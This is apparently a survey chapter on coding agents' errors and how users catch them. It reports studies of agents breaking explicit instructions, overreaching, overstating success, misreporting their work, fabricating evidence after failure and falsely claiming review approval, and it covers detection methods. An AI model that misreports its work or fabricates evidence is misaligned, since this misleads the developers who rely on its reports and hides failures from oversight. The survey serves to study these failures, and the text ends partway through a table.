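Running tests catches some of the logic errors that static analysers miss. Leith looked for the sequence described earlier (a failed test, an edit, then a pass) across 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for the 21,000-line Python tool. Fifteen of the 105 (14.3%) contained a real error that Claude fixed before committing the code, not counting cases in which Claude had broken the code on purpose.

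Eight of the 15 errors were in the tests, four were in the code under test, and three arose because Claude made a correct change without updating the tests that depended on it. As in Kiro, test code was a frequent source of errors, although eight cases against four is a small difference. A study of the project's history alone would have missed these errors, because Claude corrected them before they entered it.

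The 14.3% comes from one project with one developer and one family of models. Even if the 105 occasions were a random sample of Claude's work there, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 22%. The figure is also a lower bound on Claude's errors, because Claude wrote both the code and the tests and, like GPT-5.5 with its bank support agent, could have made the same mistake in both.

### How much agent-written code users keep

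Another way to judge generated code is to see whether users keep it. The recording tool behind SWE-chat tracks which lines the agent wrote and whether they reach a commit, which saves changes to the project's history. The April 2026 version of the study, by Baumann and colleagues, put the share of agent-written code that reached a commit at 44%, and the September 2026 version put it at 59.4%.

The rise does not necessarily mean that the agents improved. The dataset roughly tripled between the two versions, so most of the sessions are new, and a smaller share of them comes from Claude Code. Sessions in which the agent writes nearly all the committed code have also become more common, and their code survives more often (65.0%). That shift cannot explain the whole increase, because the survival rate for sessions in which the user and the agent both contribute is 55.9%, also well above 44%.

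In September, 40.6% of agent-written code did not survive. Users deleted 29.8% of all the code and rewrote another 2.7% by hand. The agent overwrote the other 8.1%, typically after the user had asked for something different.

Much of the deleted code may have worked. A developer may ask for two versions of a feature to compare them, use a short script to track down a bug and then delete it, or drop an idea after seeing it on the screen. The log shows discarded lines in each case, even though the agent did its job. In the same dataset, an AI model scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, which would be unlikely if most of the deletions were due to failures.

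Code that users keep can still be wrong. Baumann and colleagues note that users who let the agent write nearly everything may keep more of its code because they look at it less closely. The researchers also ran Semgrep, a static analyser that looks for security flaws, on the code before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 3.8 times as many security warnings per line as commits written by people alone, though a warning doesn't prove there is a vulnerability.

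## How agents misread requests and misreport their work

An agent that misunderstands a request can finish the work without a failed call and then describe the result as what the user asked for. The log shows no sign of the error unless the user objects. Researchers have looked for such errors by reading users' objections and by comparing agents' final reports with their recorded actions.

### Collecting users' objections

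Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched for objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text files, which some developers publish alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from the April 2026 version of SWE-chat. About 12,200 sessions were in code editors such as Cursor, and about 8,300 were in terminal agents, mostly Claude Code.

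The study counts an episode of "misalignment" only if the agent departed from what the developer said or meant and the developer then corrected it or complained. If a developer quietly fixed the code, or gave up and closed the session, the study has no episode. GPT-5.4 did the reading in three passes:

1. It read each session and listed possible episodes, each with quotations from the conversation. The developer's messages were complete, but long agent messages were cut to between 500 and 5,000 characters.
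2. It checked each episode against its quotations and discarded those without enough support. This left 16,118 of 29,896.
3. It labelled each remaining episode with a type, a cause, the damage done and whether anyone fixed the problem.

In over a third of the episodes discarded in the second pass, the agent had been accused of not doing something only because the chat log didn't show its actions. Two researchers checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

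The type labels are less certain. Two people independently labelled 100 episodes and gave exactly the same types in 79% of cases, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed labels in 84%. For causes, the figures were 65% and 72%. A gap of a few percentage points between two types could therefore come from the labelling.

### What users object to

The table shows how often each type occurred. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one type.

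| Type | What the agent did | All episodes | Editors | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Gave a wrong account of its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
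| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the cause of a problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Operational error | Ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Constraint violations include asking for confirmation after the developer has said not to, and turning a small database change into a full migration. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of them to "instruction-following failure", but this label does little to explain them because it means the agent ignored a clear instruction for no visible reason.

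In 44% of the episodes where an agent misread a request, the developer had left an important detail open and the agent filled it in wrongly. One developer asked "could we paginate?" and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, then had to ask how to reach the next page. Another asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's proportions, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

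In a typical case of inaccurate self-reporting, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, they got a database error about a missing column.

Most episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust in the agent but did not damage the project. The agent damaged code or another part of the system in 8.5% of episodes, and the damage was hard to undo in only 11 of the 16,118. In one of those, an agent destroyed existing user data by changing the configuration of a cloud login service. The logs show a fix for only 9.3% of episodes, though people are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it now works. Developers had to point out the problem in 91.5% of the episodes with a logged fix.

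The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of constraint violations rose in both editors and terminals. The share of inaccurate self-reporting also rose overall, but the rise wasn't statistically significant in either setting alone. Part of the overall rise may come from the growing number of terminal sessions, where inaccurate self-reporting is more common.

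### Why users seldom object to failed commands

About 460 of the 16,118 episodes are operational errors. Failed commands are far more common. The April version of SWE-chat alone contains roughly 100,000 shell calls, and about 8,000 of them would have failed at the 7.9% error rate that Lu and colleagues measured for the shell in their spreadsheet study.

The difference arises mainly because the model reads a failed command's error message and can correct the command before the user has read anything. The user may only learn about the failure if the agent gets stuck. In one such case, the agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell didn't accept. The developer pasted the error message into the chat, and the agent ran the commands separately.

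Tang and colleagues write that agents corrected 20.2% of operational errors themselves. This must refer only to the episodes with a visible fix, because 20.2% of all 460 operational errors would be 93, and their totals imply only about 45 self-corrections across all error types. Agents probably repair a much larger share of their failed commands, since an error that the agent fixes before the developer objects isn't counted as an episode.

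The study's rules also exclude many failures. GPT-5.4 was instructed to ignore failures in work the agent chose to do on its own, such as exploring the codebase. Developers also have no reason to complain about a test failure that the agent intended.

A misread request produces no such message, because the harness can check whether an edit fits the file but not whether the developer wanted it. In the slide example, the edit succeeded, and the developer's reply was the first sign of trouble.

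The data include only problems that developers notice and complain about, which is more likely for some types than others. A developer who has told an agent not to touch a file will usually object if it does. A small coding mistake is easier to fix by hand without comment, and Tang and colleagues warn that their data probably miss many of these. The data also leave out wrong code that nobody runs during the session. The 17.8% for faulty implementation is therefore a share of complaints, and incorrect code may make up a larger share of agents' actual errors.

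Many developers check only part of an agent's work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 56% said they inspect code changes, and 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions. Of those who answered a question about line-by-line code review, 69% agreed that it couldn't keep up with what agents produce.

### How often users push back

A broader count of objections comes from the September 2026 version of SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues had a language model read each user message together with the conversation before it, and sort the message into one of four groups:

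- a correction, in which the user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes direction
- a rejection, such as "undo that"
- a failure report, such as "this still doesn't work"
- anything else, including a new task or an ordinary question

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back with corrections, rejections or failure reports in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns, so users had to catch most misunderstandings themselves.

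The 45.7% is not an error rate, because "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked. The model that sorted the messages also makes mistakes. It correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time on 100 messages that two researchers had labelled. It was instructed to lean towards pushback when it was unsure and the message contained words like "wrong" or "broken", which could also appear in a request to fix an old bug. Baumann and colleagues caution against taking the labels at face value.

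Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 episodes per user message in terminal sessions, roughly a ninth of the SWE-chat rate, even though many of their terminal sessions came from the same dataset. They required evidence that the agent had departed from the request, so they didn't count users who merely changed direction. They also recorded a dispute as one episode even if it ran over several messages, each of which could count as pushback in SWE-chat. The rate at which agents provoke justified objections probably lies between the two figures.

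In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was `ExitPlanMode`, which presents its plan and accounts for only 0.1% of all calls. The plan shows how the agent has understood the request before it changes any code, so these interruptions suggest that users often discover a misreading at that point.

### What a closing report leaves out

A user who doesn't follow the work step by step depends on the agent's final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of the work this message covers in a SWE-chat release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. For each session, the study compared up to three records: the plan (what the agent said it would do), the log of tool calls, and the report (the agent's last message).

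Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, split the written plans and reports into single statements. Simple rules then sorted the statements and the tool calls into the same six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. The first measure, omission, is the share of actions that no statement in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions mentioned in the report / all actions)

The average was 0.906. In other words, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session, or about one in eleven.

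Most of this gap exists because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most 6.8% of 59 actions, and the median coverage was 5.1%. A sentence such as "I updated all twelve files" would count as mentioning one edit. Listing every action would also make a poor summary, since few users want to read about every file search.

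The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Haiku received only the report and listed the types of action it implied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared this list with the log using the F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that were listed. The average was 0.20 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. No human readers took part. Short reports also limit this score, since a list of five correct actions would score only 0.16 against a log of 59.

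According to the abstract, neither figure depended on whether the developer later had to correct the work. In the results, however, reports omitted slightly more, by about 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

The same study tested whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. It compares sequences of actions by finding the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come in between. Writing LCS for the length of that series, the two measures are:

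divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes the edit but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests.

- The plan and the log share two steps, reading and editing, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.
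- Both steps in the report appear in the plan, which gives 2/2.
- Only the edit appears in the log, which gives 1/2.
- Repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan over the log. But repair rose with the divergence between plan and log (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans closely, and to match the plan when agents departed furthest from it. Allowing for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result.

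The sorting rules could account for some of this pattern. They classify plans and reports by keywords, but the log by tool and command names. If the rules misclassify a phrase the same way in the plan and the report, the two will look alike even when the report is accurate. The result concerns only the order and type of the actions a report implies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that it shows neither an intention to mislead nor a false account of the outcome.

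### The check that failed

A separate part of the method was meant to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported. Rules, such as matching a file name, could settle slightly under half of the claims. For most of the rest, a language model judged whether the log supported the claim.

To test this step, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's answers. They found support in the log for 36, while the model had accepted 66, which was far too many. Their judgments matched the model's on 55 claims, and Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

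The paper therefore reports the method's overall result, that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, but draws no conclusions from it. The failure affects the omission figure less. A generous model would match too many claims to actions, so the true coverage may be even lower than 9.4%.

The hand-checked claims include some clear errors. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the only commands in the log excerpt were searches through test files. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

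### How often reports are wrong

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared every claim with the preceding conversation and tool results, and a second verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records supported. They did not count a claim as unfaithful only because a test was missing.

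Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The same researchers tested an automatic detector on 2,356 of the claims, and its published accuracy figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

Users seem to challenge fewer than half of these reports. The study of 20,574 sessions found about 3,640 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, so at most 18% of sessions had one. In the hand-checked sample of one report per session, the rate was 37%. The comparison is loose because a hand check also picks up small errors that a user might see and ignore.

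Yang and colleagues separately categorized 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fall into more than one category.

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when the folder contained 10 |
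| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

In many of these cases the agent had done real work and its checks had passed, but the checks covered less than the report claimed. In one session, the agent added code to create missing database tables and said this ensured the tables would exist. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each began with a comment, and the user saw the same errors after restarting the server.

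Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). These figures exclude the time the user spent reading or testing. They also cover only claims that a user caught, so they are weak evidence about the effects of claims that go unnoticed.

Unfaithful claims in these reports are easy to miss, even with the full log. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each report with the log of the work that preceded it, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them. A version that worked through a list of known problems found 87.0%, though the researchers who built that version also wrote the labels used to test it.

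Agents' reports may be more reliable when they admit a problem than when they claim the work is complete. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. Four of the nine said that code worked or had been checked when the final version had never run. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

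Serious misrepresentation is much rarer than overstatement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions, found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. The severe misconduct it describes includes agents falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work. The 37.2% figure also includes much milder errors, such as a report that described a page with a "Load more" button as having "infinite scroll".

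## When errors begin, whether agents recover, and which errors predict a failed task

In failed runs on command-line tasks, the error that decided the outcome typically came about a quarter of the way through, and its first visible sign came about nine steps later. Failed tool calls predict the outcome less well. Agents repair most of them, and runs with a few errors succeed about as often as runs with none.

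### Locating the decisive error

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 240 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line in an isolated environment. A run passes only if the environment passes the task's tests at the end. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, in three harnesses, and the 21 combinations passed between 19% and 45% of their runs. All seven models date from 2025, so newer models would probably fail less often and perhaps in different ways.

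Of a possible 5,040 runs, 3,843 finished. Zhao and colleagues kept the 89 tasks with a nearly complete set of runs, which left 610 successes and 1,184 failures. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels. The two reviewers agreed closely (Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94), but they may have agreed more because both started from the same draft.

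For each failed run, the reviewers marked three points:

- the decisive error, which is the mistake that led to the eventual failure and need not be the first mistake in the run
- lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course
- the first observable sign of the problem, such as an error message or a failed check

The reviewers knew the run had failed and worked backwards from the failure, so lock-in means only that the agent did not recover in that run. Another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

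### Early errors and late signs

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were locked into failure by about step 12. Among failed runs that showed any sign of the error, the first sign came at a median of about step 16. Roughly 28% of failed runs seem to have shown no sign.

In failed runs, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. The medians for the two events are five steps apart, so subtracting one from the other overstates how long agents typically had to recover. In 39% of failed runs the agent had no steps in which to recover, while in 239 runs (20%) it had more than ten.

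One GPT-5 run shows how an early error can stay hidden. The task was to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository's hidden `.git` folder and move to the directory containing it. The command printed nothing, which the agent took as success, but it was still outside the repository and wrote the whole site in the wrong place. The reviewers put lock-in at step 6. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when `git add -A` returned "not a git repository".

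A count of failed calls might not have included the decisive error here. If the search found no `.git` folder, the command as written would have left the shell in its current directory and returned exit code zero.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could detect such failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run, without seeing how the run ended, and judged whether the run had already locked in. Across 2,659 excerpts, 82% of its warnings were correct. It detected 18.2% of the failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

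Giving observers the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. An agent that skips a requirement can look competent to an observer who doesn't know the requirement exists. Failures caused by the environment were easier to detect, and the requirements made little difference (38% detected without them, 42% with them).

### Errors of belief

Zhao and colleagues call an error epistemic when the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the error but ignored, forgot or misread it. A competence error occurs when the agent lacks the knowledge or skill for the task, and an environment error comes from an outside obstacle.

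| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Epistemic** | **57.9%** |
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| **Competence** | **32.8%** |
| Lacking knowledge of the field or tool | 24.0% |
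| Choosing a sound plan and carrying it out badly | 8.8% |
| **Environment and other** | **9.4%** |

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it. Its first command used `sudo`, which runs another command with administrator rights, and failed because `sudo` was not found. The agent then tried `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same error. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory, so it created one in its home folder and set the rules there. Its final check showed that the rules were correct, but it checked the directory in its home folder, not `/srv/shared`.

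The second error message showed that the agent's assumption was false. `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds, so the shell could not have looked for `sudo` unless `mkdir` had already worked. Both failed calls were harmless in themselves, and the run failed because of the conclusion the agent drew from them.

Distinguishing an unchecked assumption from missing knowledge takes judgment, since an agent that knew more about `sudo` might not have made this mistake. But a few borderline cases wouldn't change the overall result, because reviewers would have to move about 40% of the unchecked assumptions into the competence group before the two groups were equal. Epistemic errors were also the largest group in each of the 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

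The type of error changes as a run proceeds. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, labeled 3,326 runs by tracing each failure back from the failed test to the earliest decision that caused it. Environment problems and missing packages clustered near the start. Edits in the wrong place, wrong theories about the bug and misread test results came later, when the agent was changing code and checking it.

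### How often agents recover

Successful runs also contain errors. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of them included at least one error that the agent recovered from. These are about 433 runs, and adding the 1,184 failures gives roughly 1,617 runs with a serious error:

433 / 1,617 ≈ 27%

By this estimate, agents recovered in about a quarter of the runs that went wrong. The recovery rate for equally serious errors may be lower, because the errors in successful runs were probably milder on average.

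*ReTerm* (2026) gives a similar figure for a model trained specifically to recover from errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model recovered from at most 32% of errors in planning, writing the solution, checking it, or managing time and resources. Only errors in using terminal commands had a higher recovery rate. The model's recovery rate was higher in every category than before the training. An AI judge decided whether each recovery had succeeded, and people then checked its decisions.

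*LH-Bench* (2026) reports a much higher recovery rate. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI turned Figma designs into working code. A language model found 590 errors in the logs of 96 runs, and the agents had corrected 70.3% of them. Failed tool calls, such as timeouts and missing files, made up 71% of the errors.

The higher rate probably reflects the kind of error, since a false assumption often produces no error message. In *LH-Bench*, agents recovered from more than 85% of errors with a structured message, such as a compiler's syntax or type error, but from only 17% of those with an ambiguous signal about the configuration.

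The figures also use different units, because *LH-Bench* counts errors and the 27% estimate counts runs. If a run contained five independent errors and the agent had a 70% chance of correcting each, it would correct all five only 17% of the time.

### What happens after lock-in

Few agents stop once a run has locked in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent did in most of its remaining steps.

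| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Zhao and colleagues count all these steps as waste, but that is clear only in hindsight. Checking its work after lock-in is the only way an agent could expose its mistake. Repairing the wrong problem does more harm, because each repair may look sensible while the original diagnosis stays unchanged.

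Agents made up evidence in 26% of failed runs, including runs they spent mostly on other things. In 84% of these cases, they started at or after lock-in, so the made-up evidence was usually a result of the failure. It may be one source of the overstated reports that users complain about.

Zhao and colleagues see the response to error signals as the main difference between successful and failed runs. Similar shares of successful and failed runs received a signal (74% and 72%). Among the runs that received one, the agent responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones.

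Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, the median time between the decisive error and lock-in is one step, and the first signal often comes later. A fairer test would compare the two groups over the same number of steps after a signal.

Raising an agent's step limit helps only up to a point. Li and colleagues measured how many tasks five models solved under different limits. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 12.7% with a limit of 10 steps, 38.0% with 40 and 41.7% with 100, and did no better with 150 or more. Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose from 28.9% with a limit of 40 steps to 32.1% with the highest limits, while its average token use more than doubled, from 544,000 to 1.18 million.

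These results fit the finding that most failed runs go wrong early, but they don't confirm it independently, because the two studies share authors and the runs that Li and colleagues released make up 71.4% of the dataset used by Zhao and colleagues.

### Do failed calls predict a failed task?

The best-known evidence that errors predict a failed task comes from agents that are now old. In *Beyond Final Code*, first circulated in March 2025, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026) examined 3,977 runs on SWE-bench Verified by eight agents submitted between October 2024 and January 2025. They searched each run's output for Python errors and compared the number of errors with whether the run solved the task.

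| Python errors in the run | Share of runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
| More than 20 | 22.6% |

Runs with errors succeeded about as often as runs without them (54.6% versus 54.4%). Runs with one or two errors had a slightly higher success rate, possibly because some agents reproduced a bug on purpose. The success rate fell steeply above ten errors, but Chen and colleagues did not adjust this correlation for task difficulty.

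*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests. The agent had a terminal and sent nearly all its requests with `curl`, a program for contacting web services. It completed 73.6% of the tasks. Unlike in the earlier evidence, errors from the web service, from `curl` and from the shell made up similar shares of calls in successful and failed tasks.

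Two of their cases show why the error rate may be uninformative. In one task, a terminal agent had to order an iPad Pro. It made quoting errors and sent requests to addresses that did not exist, but it worked around these problems and placed the order. In another group of tasks, the agent had to act as a different user. It found what looked like the right address, and the server returned a success code, but the change never took effect because it depended on browser cookies. The agent failed all ten of these tasks.

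This result is also a correlation, and the successful and failed groups contain different tasks. The data cover one model on one platform, and most of the tasks need only a few calls.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues count errors per run and Bechard and colleagues measure errors per call. If 8% of calls fail, a run with 25 calls has two errors on average and a run with 100 calls has eight. Chen and colleagues found that the number of errors correlated fairly strongly with the number of steps (0.59), so their table may partly reflect that long runs fail more often.

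### How task difficulty can mislead

A hard task can cause both more errors and more failures, so the two can be correlated even if the errors do no harm. Suppose ten agents try an easy task. Each makes two failed calls, and nine of the agents succeed. The same ten then try a hard task. Each makes ten failed calls, and one agent succeeds. Across both tasks, successful runs average 2.8 failed calls and failed runs average 9.2, but within each task, successful and failed runs have the same number.

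In the data from Chen and colleagues, Django's `IntegrityError`, a database error, occurred 168 times but in only 14 of the 500 tasks. Its frequency therefore reflects those tasks more than the agents.

Simple measures such as the size of the correct fix do not fully adjust for task difficulty. In the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, every agent failed the same 55 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Twelve of these needed at most ten changed lines in one file, and human reviewers had estimated that each would take less than an hour. The best agents found the right file in all twelve, but in ten they misjudged where the problem lay or how far the fix should reach, typically by patching a symptom.

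Comparing successful and failed runs on the same task avoids the need to measure difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção did this for run length, which earlier studies had linked to failure. When they followed each agent across different tasks, failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. When they compared agents on the same task, however, successful runs were longer on average (44.0 steps versus 39.6) and on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

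The same-task comparison is also limited because the successful and failed runs come from different agents. A strong agent might work more thoroughly on every task, which would make successful runs longer even if the extra steps didn't help. Comparing repeated runs by the same agent on each task would also control for differences between agents.

CoderForge-Preview, a public dataset of 413,278 runs on about 51,000 software tasks, includes several runs on many of the tasks, so successful and failed runs can be compared on the same task. One part has 77,169 runs, and 3,381 of its tasks have both a success and a failure. When a self-published analysis paired successful and failed runs at random across tasks, the failed run had more shell commands 70% of the time. When both runs were on the same task, the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

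| Comparison | Held constant | Which runs were longer |
|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and Assunção, across tasks | Agent | Failed runs, for all 19 agents |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção, within tasks | Task | Successful runs, on 63% of tasks |
| CoderForge-Preview, across tasks | Neither | Failed runs, in 70% of pairs |
| CoderForge-Preview, within tasks | Task | Failed runs, in 53% of pairs |

### Patterns that survive on the same task

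The analysis of CoderForge-Preview tested more than 30 patterns of behavior in this way, and six met its standard. For each pattern, it took the pairs of runs on the same task in which only one run showed the pattern, and counted how often that run was the one that failed. A result of 50% would mean the pattern gives no information about which run failed. The table shows four of the six, all measured over the first 30% of each run.

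| Pattern early in the run | Pairs compared | Pairs in which the failed run showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited three or more files | 2,428 | 63.7% |
| Ran an identical command twice | 6,510 | 59.6% |
| Ran more than five commands that were not tests | 11,369 | 57.5% |
| Used fewer than 40% of its commands for testing | 12,286 | 56.3% |

These comparisons control only for the task, so they don't show that telling an agent to test earlier would make it succeed more often. An agent that has already located a bug can choose a relevant test, so early testing may result from understanding the problem.

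The patterns are also weak predictors. The testing pattern, for example, identifies the failed run in only 56 out of 100 pairs.

The analysis defines "early" as the first 30% of a run, which could inflate some of the figures. That is 30 steps in a 100-step run but 15 in a 50-step run, so a longer run has more chances to repeat a command or edit a third file. This probably explains only part of the result, since failed runs were rarely much more active than successful ones on the same task. The testing measure is a share of commands, so run length affects it less.

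Repeating a command can be good practice, as when an agent runs a test, changes the code and runs the same test again. The count includes such cases, yet repetition is still linked with failure. This suggests that agents that repeat a command without learning anything fail more often than the 59.6% implies.

Reading before editing showed no benefit. In pairs where only one run viewed a file before changing it, that run was the successful one 48.2% of the time. Where only one run searched the code before editing, it was the successful one 47.5% of the time. A likely explanation is that a struggling agent goes through more rounds of reading, editing and testing, so its log contains more examples of apparently careful work.

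Mehtiyev and Assunção seem to find the opposite. Across the 19 agents they studied, those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their actions on checking also did better (0.50).

Unlike the result for run length, these correlations compare agents, with one data point for each. The agents kept much the same habits on simple and complex tasks. Claude 3 Opus, the weakest of the 19, began editing immediately, while Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands waited until about step 9. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of reading first from that of a better model. The Trae agent with ByteDance's Doubao model is also a clear exception to the correlation for checking, since it solved 78.5% of tasks while using only 0.1% of its actions for checks.

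In both sources, an early first edit is associated with failure. In CoderForge-Preview, when one of two runs on the same task failed and only one made its first edit within the first 15% of its steps, the early-editing run was the failed one 57% of the time. Run length could again affect this measure, because a first edit at step 6 falls within the first 15% of a 60-step run but not of a 30-step run.

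The CoderForge-Preview results also show that a small sample can mislead. In the first 2,000 runs, a long stretch of reasoning at the start appeared to predict failure in 59.5% of same-task pairs, but across all 77,169 runs the figure fell to 51.0%. For repeated commands, the figure rose from 52.3% to 59.6%.

### Different mixes, equal results

Agents can reach the same success rate with quite different mixes of actions. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair used the same harness but different models, and their success rates differed by no more than one percentage point over at least 50 shared tasks.

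They measured six features of each agent's work:

- the number of actions
- the share spent exploring and reading
- the number of changes to files other than tests
- the number of test runs
- the number of failed commands repeated immediately
- the number of actions after the last useful edit or passing test

All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two of the six, and 58 differed on at least three.

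The same agent behaves differently each time it runs, so some differences between agents would appear by chance. To measure this, Badertdinov and Golubev split each agent's repeated runs into two groups and compared them. The two groups differed clearly on three or more features in 0.8% of cases, compared with 97% for pairs of different agents.

| Features with a clear difference | Same agent, compared with itself | Different agents, similar success rates |
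|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

This comparison controls for the harness, the tasks and random variation between runs. It matches agents only on overall success rate, so two agents that each solve half of the tasks might solve different halves. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge this, and also found cases in which two agents worked very differently on tasks that both solved in all five attempts. The design shows that the differences are real, but some may be small.

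The mix of actions also changes with reasoning effort, which users can set for many models. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised it from low to very high for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the average number of actions per run rose from 31.3 to 54.4. More than half of the extra actions went to exploring and reading, and the number of actions after the last useful step did not increase. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

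## What the distribution of actions and errors means for oversight

A developer can check a coding agent's work by approving calls before they run, interrupting the agent, reading its final message, reading the session log or reviewing the code change. Each check exposes different errors. Failed calls are concentrated in command execution, while the errors users object to are mostly in how the agent interprets the request or reports its work, so a check that catches one group can miss the other entirely.

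The entries in the table are inferences from how each check works, not measured detection rates.

| Error | Approving calls | Interrupting | Final message | Session log | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
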